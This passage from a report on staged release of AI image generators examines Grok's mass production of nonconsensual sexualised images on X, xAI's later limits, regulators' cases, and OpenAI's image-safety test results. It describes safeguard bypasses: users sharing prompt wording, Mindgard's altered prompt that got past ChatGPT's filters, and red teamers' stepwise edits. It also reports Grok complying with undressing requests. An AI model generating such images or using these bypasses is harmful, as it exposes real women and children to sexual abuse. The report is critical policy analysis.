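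Within weeks of the launch, 14 advocacy groups, including EPIC (2025), asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate xAI. xAI did not offer the spicy setting for uploaded photos, but the tool could still generate nude pictures resembling particular people. The exception for uploads suggests that xAI understood the danger of letting someone undress a private person in a photograph, yet its photo-editing feature on X created that danger four months later.

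X also had a legal duty to consider such risks in advance, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the dangers of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual reports and found no assessment of Grok in any of them. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from press reports, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

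### How the misuse spread

The surge began on 29 December, shortly after Musk announced that users could edit any image on X with one click, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) dates the sharp rise in interest to two days later, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that post and 14 times as many in the next nine. Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to an analysis by the firm Peryton Intelligence quoted in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

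X users could edit a photo someone had posted by replying with a request to Grok's public account. With a separate editing tool, they would have had to save the photo, upload it and post the result themselves. Grok posted the altered picture publicly, where the person in the photo and her followers could see it. Strangers replied to women's pictures of themselves, asking Grok to remove the women's clothes.

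Other users also learned from the public replies which requests worked. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters requested nonconsensual images of real women or minors. Users coached one another on wording and suggested further changes to pictures Grok had already made. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok put a bikini on the body of a woman killed by an immigration agent and accepted a request to put a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor.

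Outsiders could collect and count the images because Grok posted them in public. They could not count images made in Grok's standalone app, so all the published totals leave out whatever people made in private. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection group, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

### Estimates of volume

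The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, and the New York Times each estimated how many of Grok's posts on X were sexualised. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a third group, AI Forensics, measured the share of people shown in minimal clothing.

| Estimate by | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
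| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Realistic people in sexual poses, underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65% | About 3 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | The same sample | The same, if the person was clearly under 18 | 0.5% | About 23,000 |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
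| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | No total |

The center multiplied its percentages by the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period. With a random sample of 20,000, chance would move the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. Errors by the software that sorted the images matter more. The center reports that the software's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, is 95%. That score is consistent with a true total between about 2.7 million and 3.3 million, depending on whether the software flagged too many images or too few.

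The estimate for children is based on 101 images that people checked by hand. With a sample this small, sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle overstates the evidence by describing these pictures as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The center's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and its definition includes children in swimwear, so some of the images may have been legal.

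The center's count of 3 million includes invented people, users who edited pictures of themselves and photos that were already sexual, because the center did not see the prompts or the original photos. The count therefore does not measure how many people Grok undressed against their will. The Trinity College sample suggests that most requests were nonconsensual, but it was small, and the researcher may have found the posts by looking for such requests.

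Musk sued the center in 2023 over its research on hate speech, so it is not a neutral party. (A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January.) But the Times used different software and a narrower definition, and it still arrived at well over a million images. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a picture, and many of Grok's images showed swimwear rather than nudity, but these differences are not enough to explain such a large gap.

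### The limits xAI added

xAI first warned its users. At the start of January, X's safety account wrote that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. Musk made a similar threat, after earlier replying "perfect" to a Grok picture with his own head on a body in a bikini, according to Masnick and Bode of the website Techdirt. The company then changed the product twice.

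| Date in January 2026 | Change | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Only paying users can make images with Grok on X | Undress people, if they paid |
| 14 January | X says Grok's account will no longer show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users | Get pictures of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, or make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website |

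The payment rule greatly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. It stopped people who would join a trend for fun but not pay for it, and it tied each remaining user to a billing record, which makes abusers easier to trace. ElevenLabs had restricted voice cloning in the same way in 2023. But subscribers could still make the same images with Grok, and these were just as harmful to the women in them. xAI was also now earning money from anyone who kept misusing the tool.

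X described the second change, which dealt with the content itself, as a ban for everyone, but IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported a narrower promise that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal. X also declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. In July, xAI sued a user over abuse material made with Grok, while facing lawsuits itself over such images. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make abuse material, in some cases after X reported them.

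### Did the limits hold?

The limits held fairly well on X at first. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. A payment rule reduces the number of requests but does not necessarily change what people ask for, so such a large fall in the share suggests that xAI had also begun to filter content, perhaps before announcing it.

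The same group found that Grok's app and website still produced far more explicit pictures than X did, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January the group was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors, and it reported them to the French authorities. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in the center's sample were still up on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

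Later tests found that Grok could still make forbidden images:

- Reuters got sexualised images of people even after telling Grok that they had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).
- In June, researchers found that users could still make fake nudes, as Hutchinson (2026), in *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, reported. The same week, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images that remained on Grok's platform.
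- In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*.

Accounts of the September findings differ. *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*, in the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus, reported that X had brought Grok under control and that the remaining problem was what users posted. The accounts may both be partly right, since a filter can stop most requests and still fail for people who keep trying.

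### The official investigations

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new measures "a welcome development" but kept the case open. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, and announced later that month that its staff would test X and Grok with their own accounts. Because xAI is excluded, the case probably doesn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where testers had found the most explicit images.

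On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's handling of illegal content and complaints. Its staff had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X, and the company had fixed this. Ofcom is still gathering evidence and has not issued a provisional decision, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to block the site in the UK.

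The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed Grok's risks and whether it sent the Commission a report on them before adding Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Of these investigations, this one is the closest to a review of whether xAI should have tested the feature before releasing it. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December.

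California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January (Common Sense Media, 2026). Several countries banned Grok, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. A ban works faster than an investigation, but it cuts off people who use the chatbot for harmless purposes, and it cannot remove pictures of a country's citizens that people make abroad.

Some of the people in the pictures have gone to court themselves. In July, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In November, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on lawsuits by people who say that Grok made naked images from their childhood photos.

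### What an invitation stage could have revealed

A short trial of the editing feature with a few thousand X users would have exposed the problem quickly. If they had behaved as the public did in January, at least four in ten images would have been sexualised, and a reviewer would have noticed within minutes. A random sample of 600 images would have had about a 95% chance of including a sexualised picture of a child. Invited users would probably have behaved better, because they would have had fewer abusive examples to copy. But even at a tenth of the public's rate, 100 images would probably have included several sexualised ones.

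xAI could also have used the trial to see how users learn from one another's prompts, which is hard to discover by testing one request at a time. But the people in the photos would not have agreed to take part, and an invited user could have humiliated them in front of everyone on X. xAI could have reduced this risk by keeping Grok's replies private during the trial, or by letting testers edit only photos of volunteers.

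xAI could have recognised the basic danger without a trial. OpenAI had blocked uploads of realistic faces to DALL·E 2 in 2022, "nudifier" apps had drawn millions of visitors in 2023, and the letter to the Federal Trade Commission had warned about Grok in particular. An employee could have given Grok a colleague's photo, with permission, and asked it to show the colleague in a bikini. If Grok complied, xAI could have fixed the filter before launch. Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day over the nine days to 8 January, by the Times's cautious estimate.

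## ChatGPT Images: release to all users on the strength of tests

Like xAI, OpenAI has let a huge number of users edit photographs of real people without an invitation stage, but it built and tested filters first. It has released five versions of ChatGPT's image generator this way since March 2025. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 gradually and watched how people used it. For the newer models it has relied on tests before launch, so outsiders have to judge each release mainly by how good those tests were.

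### The launch in GPT-4o

OpenAI first showed pictures made by GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in May 2024. It released the feature more than ten months later, after Google had released a similar one in Gemini, as Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. Until then, ChatGPT had passed image requests to DALL·E, a separate model. GPT-4o made the pictures itself, which helped it follow detailed instructions, write readable text in pictures and alter uploaded photos. OpenAI wrote in its own *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that it had long believed image generation should be "a primary capability of our language models".

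OpenAI planned to start releasing the feature to free and paying users on 25 March 2025, and to large organisations, schools and outside developers later, according to *Introductie van 4o-beeldgeneratie*, a Dutch edition of its launch post. On 26 March, Sam Altman postponed access for free users, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new image generator is now 'delayed for a while'* reported. Demand probably explains the delay. Around the time free users got the feature, Altman wrote that OpenAI had added a million users in an hour, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Viral Image Generator Is Now Available To Free Users*. Paying subscribers therefore had access before free users, but OpenAI had not planned this as a safety stage.

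### Public figures and private photographs

OpenAI also relaxed a rule it had kept since DALL·E 2, under which it tried to block every picture of a public figure. GPT-4o could depict adult public figures unless they opted out, although OpenAI still tried to block sexual, hateful and some violent pictures of them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the change could help with education, history, satire and political speech.

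That argument is reasonable, since a complete ban blocks a cartoon of a president as well as a fake photograph. But an opt-out requires the person depicted to act, and they may not think of it until a damaging picture is circulating. Six months later, OpenAI instead required living public figures to opt in to being depicted in Sora 2 by recording a cameo. The stricter rule for video makes some sense, because a moving, talking fake is probably more convincing than a still one.

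The new ability to edit photographs mattered more for private individuals. OpenAI had limited uploads of photos of people to a pilot group for the first Sora. Less than four months later, it let ordinary ChatGPT users edit still photos of adults. It did not allow edits to realistic photos of children and refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist.

To enforce the rule on children, OpenAI adapted the classifier it had built for Sora. In a test, the new version recognised 97% of 1,113 realistic pictures of children but only 77.6% of 919 realistic pictures of adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, accepting some inconvenience to adults in order to keep out more children's photos. If the results carried over to real use, up to about a fifth of adults would have had trouble editing pictures of themselves.

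### The tests behind the first release

Before the launch, outside red teamers tried to make GPT-4o produce forbidden pictures. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test and used software to write a second test. A third used text prompts that reflected what OpenAI called real-world scenarios. The results below are for the complete system, in which ChatGPT could refuse a request before it reached the filters.

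| Test | Safe results | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Red teamers' conversations | 97.1% | 14.4% |
| Conversations written by software | 97.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 93.2% | 0.7% |

ChatGPT's own refusals added little safety in these tests. On the red teamers' conversations, the filters alone produced safe results 95.5% of the time and blocked 5.9% of harmless requests. Adding ChatGPT's refusals cut unsafe results by about a third but more than doubled the mistaken refusals.

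The test closest to ordinary use had the lowest safety score, and OpenAI did not explain why. The company chose these prompts from different categories of risk, so the score does not mean that 6.8% of all ChatGPT images would break the rules. Still, the result suggests that a system can do well against red teamers and somewhat worse on the requests people actually make.

OpenAI also tested for the fault that had led Google to stop Gemini from depicting people a year earlier. It asked for pictures of subjects such as America's founding fathers and checked whether the people shown had the expected race and other attributes. GPT-4o scored 97% and DALL·E 3 92%. Google's failure had shown that this test was needed, and OpenAI could then run it with little effort.

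### Who got the later versions

OpenAI released the developers' version of the first model in April 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. After that, OpenAI mostly released new versions to ChatGPT users and developers at the same time.

| Version | Date | First access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation | 25 March 2025 | Paying ChatGPT users, then free users after a delay |
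| 1.5 | 16 December 2025 | ChatGPT users and developers |
| 2.0 | 21 April 2026 | All ChatGPT users, with a "thinking" mode for subscribers |
| 2.5 | 8 September 2026 | All ChatGPT users, and developers |
| 2.6 | 4 November 2026 | ChatGPT users and developers |

OpenAI faced competitive pressure over the timing of at least one release. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) described version 1.5 as part of a race against Google's image generator, Nano Banana, during a "code red" at OpenAI.

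For version 2.0, index.vn's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with thinking mode* reported that everyone got the basic model, while paying users also got a mode that plans a picture before drawing it. *OpenAI Beefs Up ChatGPT's Image Generation Model* also described a worldwide release with a stronger version for subscribers. Limiting the stronger version to subscribers may have slowed its misuse a little, but planning also uses more computing power, which is an ordinary reason to charge for it.

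A few businesses tried version 2.5 before everyone else. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) quotes early customers, including the video company Higgsfield AI, praising how well the models edit pictures, but the quotes give little evidence about misuse.

Version 2.6 added short GIF animations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). OpenAI had closed its video app six months earlier. A check designed for still pictures might miss a meaning that appears only when the picture moves, so the results for 2.5 cannot be carried over to animations. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate card for 2.6 that covers its abilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance.

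There is a decent case for releasing an upgrade without an invitation stage. The public already has the previous version, and OpenAI kept the same basic safety stack from version 1.5 to 2.5, so an invitation stage would hold back only what is new in the model. But a fault in a new version now reaches far more people at once. By November 2026 people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models, nearly 300 times as many as with DALL·E 2 in September 2022.

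### Why fewer catches did not mean more unsafe pictures

To test version 2.0, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures and ran them in both modes. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined whether it counted as a violation. OpenAI then measured how many violations its filters would have caught. Thinking mode produced so few violations on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get enough for a useful measurement.

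| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations the filters caught (recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations the filters missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| All images that were harmless or blocked | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The filters missed violations about three times as often in thinking mode as in standard mode, but the final share of safe results was almost the same because the model made violating pictures only about a third as often. The share of hostile prompts that led to an unsafe picture reaching the user is the rate at which the model made violating pictures multiplied by the rate at which the filters missed them. This gives 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.9%, in standard mode and 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.8%, in thinking mode.

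OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn a dangerous request into a safe picture where it could. For example, someone asking for a gory photograph might get a bloodless scene. The model probably removed the most obvious violations and left subtler ones, which are harder for any filter to detect. The prompt check's results fit that explanation, since it detected 77.2% of the violations in standard mode but only 47.8% in thinking mode.

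The grading is a weak point. Ten judgements reduce the effect of a single mistake, but they don't help if the grading model consistently misclassifies a certain kind of picture. If the filters also miss that kind of unsafe picture, it gets through and is counted as safe, so the true recall could be lower than the published figure.

### The results for version 2.5

For version 2.5, OpenAI gave developers two models, Flare for most uses and Sunburst for slower, more precise work. It tested both, along with version 2.0, on a new set of hostile prompts and reported how often each would have shown the user an unsafe picture.

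| Type of prompt | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
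| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Both new models did better overall than 2.0, but none of the differences in this table is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two models only on the prompts where their outcomes differed, to check whether chance could explain why one did better on more of them. The overall percentages fit a test of roughly 2,200 to 2,600 prompts, which would mean Sunburst showed only about a dozen fewer unsafe pictures than 2.0. The extremism results fit a set of 39 prompts, so the fall from 2.56% to zero may reflect a single picture. Version 2.5 may well be safer, but the test was too small to show it.

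These figures are not comparable with those in the card for 2.0, because the two cards use different measures. The earlier card implies that about 0.9% of results from 2.0 were unsafe, whereas the later card gives 1.64% for the same version. Sunburst did better than 2.0 on the same prompts, but comparing its 1.09% with the earlier card's 0.9% would wrongly suggest that safety had got worse.

The filters also matter more for some subjects than for others. Sunburst itself produced a safe picture for 90.4% of political prompts but only 10.4% of sexual ones, for which the safety stack blocked another 89.1%. OpenAI therefore relies almost completely on its filters to stop sexual images, and a user who found a way past them would probably get the image they asked for.

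The card identifies more convincing deepfakes as the main new danger of version 2.5 but gives no separate result for them. OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in the "Other" category, along with religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and several other things, so the 1.64% figure does not show how often the filters would fail to stop fake photographs of real people. Sora 2's card at least had a separate line for sexual content with a real person's likeness.

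Neither image card gives an over-refusal rate, though OpenAI had published one for both GPT-4o and Sora 2. On OpenAI's developer forum, *API Issue* describes version 2.0 rejecting harmless requests sent from outside software, even with moderation set to low, while ChatGPT accepted the same requests. This is one developer's account, but OpenAI's published results don't show how common the problem is.

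### Pictures that could help make a weapon

OpenAI did no new tests for catastrophic risks before releasing GPT-4o's image generator, although its system card said the model could, without safety checks, draw schematics and instructions for making weapons. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI tested for such risks with prompts asking for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a beginner produce dangerous substances, including biological toxins. A bioweapons expert judged that a limited number of the results were accurate enough that they might help.

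OpenAI gives extra safeguards to models it rates as having "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. It applied them to version 2.0 as a precaution. A new rule for images covers all user uploads and everything the model draws, and the safety system stops a request if either breaks the rule. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across conversations and can suspend accounts. It tested the image filter on 772 dangerous pictures and reported that the filter performed about as well as the equivalent text filter, but gave no figures for either.

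OpenAI changed the test for version 2.5. It gave the image models the questions it uses to measure language models' knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, and told the models to write their reasoning and answer inside a picture. It graded only the final answers. Neither model reached the "High" threshold in either subject, but OpenAI kept the biology safeguards.

That was sensible, because the second result does not contradict the first. One test assessed whether particular pictures could help a beginner, and the other measured how well the models answered exam questions. A model might fail a hard exam and still draw an accurate diagram, especially if it can look things up, as version 2.0 could in thinking mode.

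Expert testing is better suited to this danger than a gradual release. Very few invited users would ask for such a picture, so months of watching them would teach OpenAI little. OpenAI also can't rely on learning from mistakes, because a single one might contribute to many deaths.

### What the tests could not tell OpenAI

For known kinds of prohibited images, OpenAI's tests can replace much of what an invitation stage would provide. The company can quickly run thousands of hostile prompts through a model, repeat them after each change and compare two versions fairly. A few hundred friendly testers would take a long time to make as many serious attempts.

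But as with Sora 2, a fixed set of prompts cannot show how often people will attempt misuse, and neither card gives a rate from real use. In September 2026 the volume was 3 billion images a week. At that volume, filters that let through 1% of hostile requests would allow about 300 unsafe images a week if one request in 100,000 were hostile, and about 30,000 if one in 1,000 were.

The tests also could not show what happens to a picture after someone shares it, and the cards for 2.0 and 2.5 do not report how often the C2PA metadata and invisible watermark survive sharing. Unlike Grok's public replies on X, pictures made in ChatGPT are private by default, so outsiders cannot count the abusive ones.

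The third gap is new forms of misuse, some of which outside researchers have found. On 1 January 2026, two weeks after the release of version 1.5, the British AI security company Mindgard discovered that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail to stop sexualised images of both invented and real people. Mindgard told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026).

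In June, when version 2.0 was current, Mindgard got sexualised and graphically violent pictures from a prompt that looked harmless. It was a slightly altered version of one that people were sharing online to make funny images, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). OpenAI said it had acted on the findings. Neither of Mindgard's discoveries gives a failure rate, so they do not refute OpenAI's figure of about 99% safe results, but they show that a high average can hide a weakness that anyone who learns of it can exploit repeatedly.

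Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence and took no part in the research, called the companies' task "mountainous", because better protections lead people to invent new ways around them. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that it could override the safeguards of every AI system it tested. An invitation stage might have exposed the June problem if the testers had shared jokes and altered one another's prompts, but a small group of professionals would probably have missed it. In September OpenAI made such sharing easier by letting ChatGPT users attach the prompt to a picture, so that others could try it with their own photos.

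OpenAI has since published a fuller evaluation of one of its safeguards, a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. The model card, released on 16 November 2026, covers the classifier's performance in live use and across demographic groups, as well as trials with outside partners (OpenAI, 2026). Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed it as a rare disclosure in a field where platforms depend on a few opaque classifiers. A similar evaluation of the ChatGPT Images filters in live use would give outsiders some of the evidence that the fixed tests leave out.

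## How the cases compare, and what the law now requires

Developers opened some generators to everyone on the first day and kept others closed for years. The table compares nine systems and shows the time from the first announced outside users to the day anyone eligible could sign up without an invitation, even if they had to pay.

| System | Time to general availability | Main limits | Safety evidence published by the time access widened | Stated reason for widening, or the nearest to one | What the developer tightened |
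|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Just under 6 months | Invitations, quotas, no uploads of realistic faces | Flag rate in May 2022, one ratio in July, no figures in September | Filters improved through use | Face and likeness filters, before open sign-up |
| Stable Diffusion | 12 days from researchers to everyone | Weights only for approved researchers | None on misuse | Openness | Nothing in copies already downloaded |
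| Voice Engine (voice cloning) | Not reached after about 3 years | Chosen partners, then approved businesses | No figures | "Broader access" for eligible customers | Recorded consent, matched to the voice sample |
| Sora | About 10 months | Invitations, then paying adults in some countries; uploads of people only in a pilot | Results for nudity, elections and children | Time for society to develop rules | Filter thresholds, before launch |
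| ChatGPT Images | A short delay for free users in 2025, none since | No edits to realistic photos of children | Filter tests in system cards | Image generation as a core ability of ChatGPT | Safeguards that outside researchers had bypassed |
| Genie 3 | Nearly 6 months, to US subscribers | Invitations, then a high price | No results on misuse | Testers had found new uses | Time in each world, cut to 60 seconds |
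| Sora 2 app | About 1 month, in four countries | Invitations, recorded consent for likenesses | Filter results in six categories | A "limited time" opening | Rules on characters, actors and some dead celebrities |
| Grok photo editing on X | None | Few | No assessment of Grok in X's EU risk reports | One-click editing as a new feature | Payment, then a ban on undressing real people |
| Seedance 2.0 | None in China, about 8 weeks to the US | Country by country, no uploads of real faces | An outside red team, but no results | New safeguards | Faces, characters and watermarks, after the Chinese launch |

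How long a company waited to release a system is a poor guide to how dangerous the system was. Voice Engine could copy a stranger's voice without consent, and Grok's photo editor could do the same with a stranger's likeness. OpenAI has kept voice cloning from the general public for about three years, while xAI gave photo editing to X's users all at once.

### Do invitations limit harm?

DALL·E 2 and Voice Engine suggest that limiting access to invited users helps reduce misuse. Reviewers confirmed few violations among DALL·E 2's first users, and Voice Engine's partners had agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent. But OpenAI had other safeguards in both cases, so any reduction in misuse was only partly due to the invitations.

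Sora 2 and Stable Diffusion count against the claim. Fake Sora 2 videos of protesters drew millions of views while the app was still invite-only, and Stable Diffusion's weights leaked when only researchers were supposed to have them. Seedance's videos also spread beyond China, even though access was limited to that country.

ChatGPT Images and Grok are more useful to compare because neither had an invitation stage, but OpenAI tested its filters before release, while xAI added limits only after users had made many sexualised images. The comparison is incomplete because outsiders cannot count the abusive pictures that people make in ChatGPT, but it suggests that limiting what users can do to a real person's photograph prevents more harm than limiting the number of users.

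### Does safety evidence decide when access widens?

OpenAI's decision to add a thousand DALL·E 2 users a week in May 2022 is the clearest case in favour of staged release, since the company supported it by publishing the rate at which content was flagged. OpenAI also held back uploads of people when it launched the first Sora, because it had not yet learned how subscribers would use them. ByteDance added safeguards before it released Seedance abroad, but only after Hollywood studios had threatened to sue.

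Other steps had little to do with new safety evidence. OpenAI published less about DALL·E 2 as it let in more people. It opened Sora 2 to other companies' software six days after launching the app, and it delayed free access to ChatGPT's image generator, probably because of demand. In these cases, safety evidence seems to have had more influence on which features a developer opened than on when it opened them.

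Outsiders find this hard to check partly because, as Solaiman and colleagues note, developers rarely, if ever, share how they reach release decisions. The researchers also list competitive pressure among the forces that push companies towards faster deployment and wider access.

### Do tests before release predict later problems?

Tests and early warnings have often identified the kind of problem that appeared later. Red teamers found that step-by-step editing could get past the first Sora's filters, a risk that returned with remixing in the Sora 2 app. Google's Imagen paper warned of biased pictures of people. Google later tried to correct this bias in Gemini, but its tests missed a fault that the correction introduced.

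The tests have been much worse at predicting how often safeguards would fail when other people used the tools. Sora 2's filters did well in tests on political persuasion, but OpenAI published no test of fake news reports, and NewsGuard got the tool to produce videos for most of the false claims it tried. Mindgard likewise found ways around ChatGPT's image safeguards despite their high average scores.

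One general reason for this, according to Basdevant and colleagues, is that safety depends heavily on where and how people use a model, and the model lacks much of the information needed to judge that. For example, OpenAI apparently learned from users' complaints that innocent-looking cameo videos could be a form of harassment.

Better tests would have done little to prevent the misuse of Grok or the copyright disputes over Sora 2, because xAI and OpenAI knew or had good reason to know about those risks before launch.

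### The case for staging

The main argument for staged release is that problems appear while few people are affected and the developer can still respond. This works best when the model stays on the developer's servers. The *Deployment Guidance* from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, describes such hosted access as a way to restrict and monitor use.

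Staging can also help a developer that plans to publish a model's weights. *Video Deepfake Abuse* suggests that watching users during a hosted stage could show that the model needs unlearning, further training to remove an ability such as generating nudity. The developer can then change the weights before anyone downloads them. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) similarly proposed publishing the research and general design first, then offering an API or a website for trying the model, and releasing the weights once people understand its safety better.

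A second argument is that a delay gives other people time to prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls GPT-2 the standard example of using time as a policy tool. The paper draws on Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that an open model's risk should be compared with that of its substitutes. It also cites Shevlane and Dafoe, who ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can use it to put a fix in place. By these standards, delaying the first Sora was less useful once Kling was available, and the Voice Engine preview was more useful if it persuaded banks to stop accepting voices as passwords.

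*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a head start as a mathematical game between a defender and an attacker. A public release gives both sides the newest model, while an early release gives it only to the defender and leaves the attacker one generation behind. The paper compares these options for five language models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and finds that the benefit depends on the gap between the two sides rather than on how capable the newest model is.

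The game concerns general-purpose models, but it suggests a use for staged release that media companies have largely neglected. OpenAI could have given deepfake-detection companies a month with Sora 2 to train their software on its videos before the public started posting them. That would help against deception, because a detector can warn viewers that a news clip is fake, but it would do little about sexual deepfakes, which developers have to prevent or find and remove quickly.

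### The case against staging

Critics object that developers choose the testers and then judge the results themselves. More than four in five of DALL·E 2's first users had a tie to OpenAI, and the artists who tested the first Sora complained that they needed approval to share what they made. Solaiman and colleagues point out that choosing outsiders well is hard even for a developer acting in good faith. If it picks experts from a few priority fields, it may miss useful contributions from people it did not think to invite.

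Gipiškis and colleagues argue that deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement, and that under the EU's AI Act, safety engineers and their managers should not make the moral part alone. They should find out what society accepts. In mature industries a technical standard may answer that question, but general-purpose AI does not yet have such a standard. A developer that asks only its own testers whether to proceed leaves out the people most likely to appear in a deepfake.

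Limiting access can also help market a product. Barrington and Farid attributed part of Sora 2's early demand to its invitations, and people paid strangers for codes. This does not prove that OpenAI used safety as a pretext, since one decision can serve both purposes. But a developer that benefits from a waiting list has a reason to keep it longer, or drop it sooner, than safety requires.

Independent researchers and people in poorer countries may also have to wait the longest. Solaiman's 2023 scale ranked systems by how much of them a developer releases. Solaiman and colleagues later asked what people need to use a released system, which they divided into resources, technical usability and usefulness for a given purpose. A generator that costs $200 a month is available to the public, but many researchers can't afford it. Solaiman and colleagues also warn that blocking whole regions denies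 people the benefits and can widen gaps in technical skill.

The cases support this complaint only in part. OpenAI launched the Sora 2 app in the United States and Canada, and Google at first limited Project Genie to American subscribers. But CapCut offered Seedance 2.0 in Indonesia, the Philippines, Brazil and other middle-income countries before Japan and the United States. Early access is not always an advantage, because users in those countries also got any faults that ByteDance had not yet found. Solaiman and colleagues note that some languages are common in regions with fewer resources for monitoring and intervention.

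They do not conclude that staging is a mistake, and they write that setting a time frame for releasing weights can help people understand threats and trust the process. A published timetable would have answered some of DALL·E 2's critics, who did not know in the summer of 2022 whether OpenAI would ever open it fully. But a developer may feel bound by a date even when its tests go badly.

### A proposal for regulators to run access tiers

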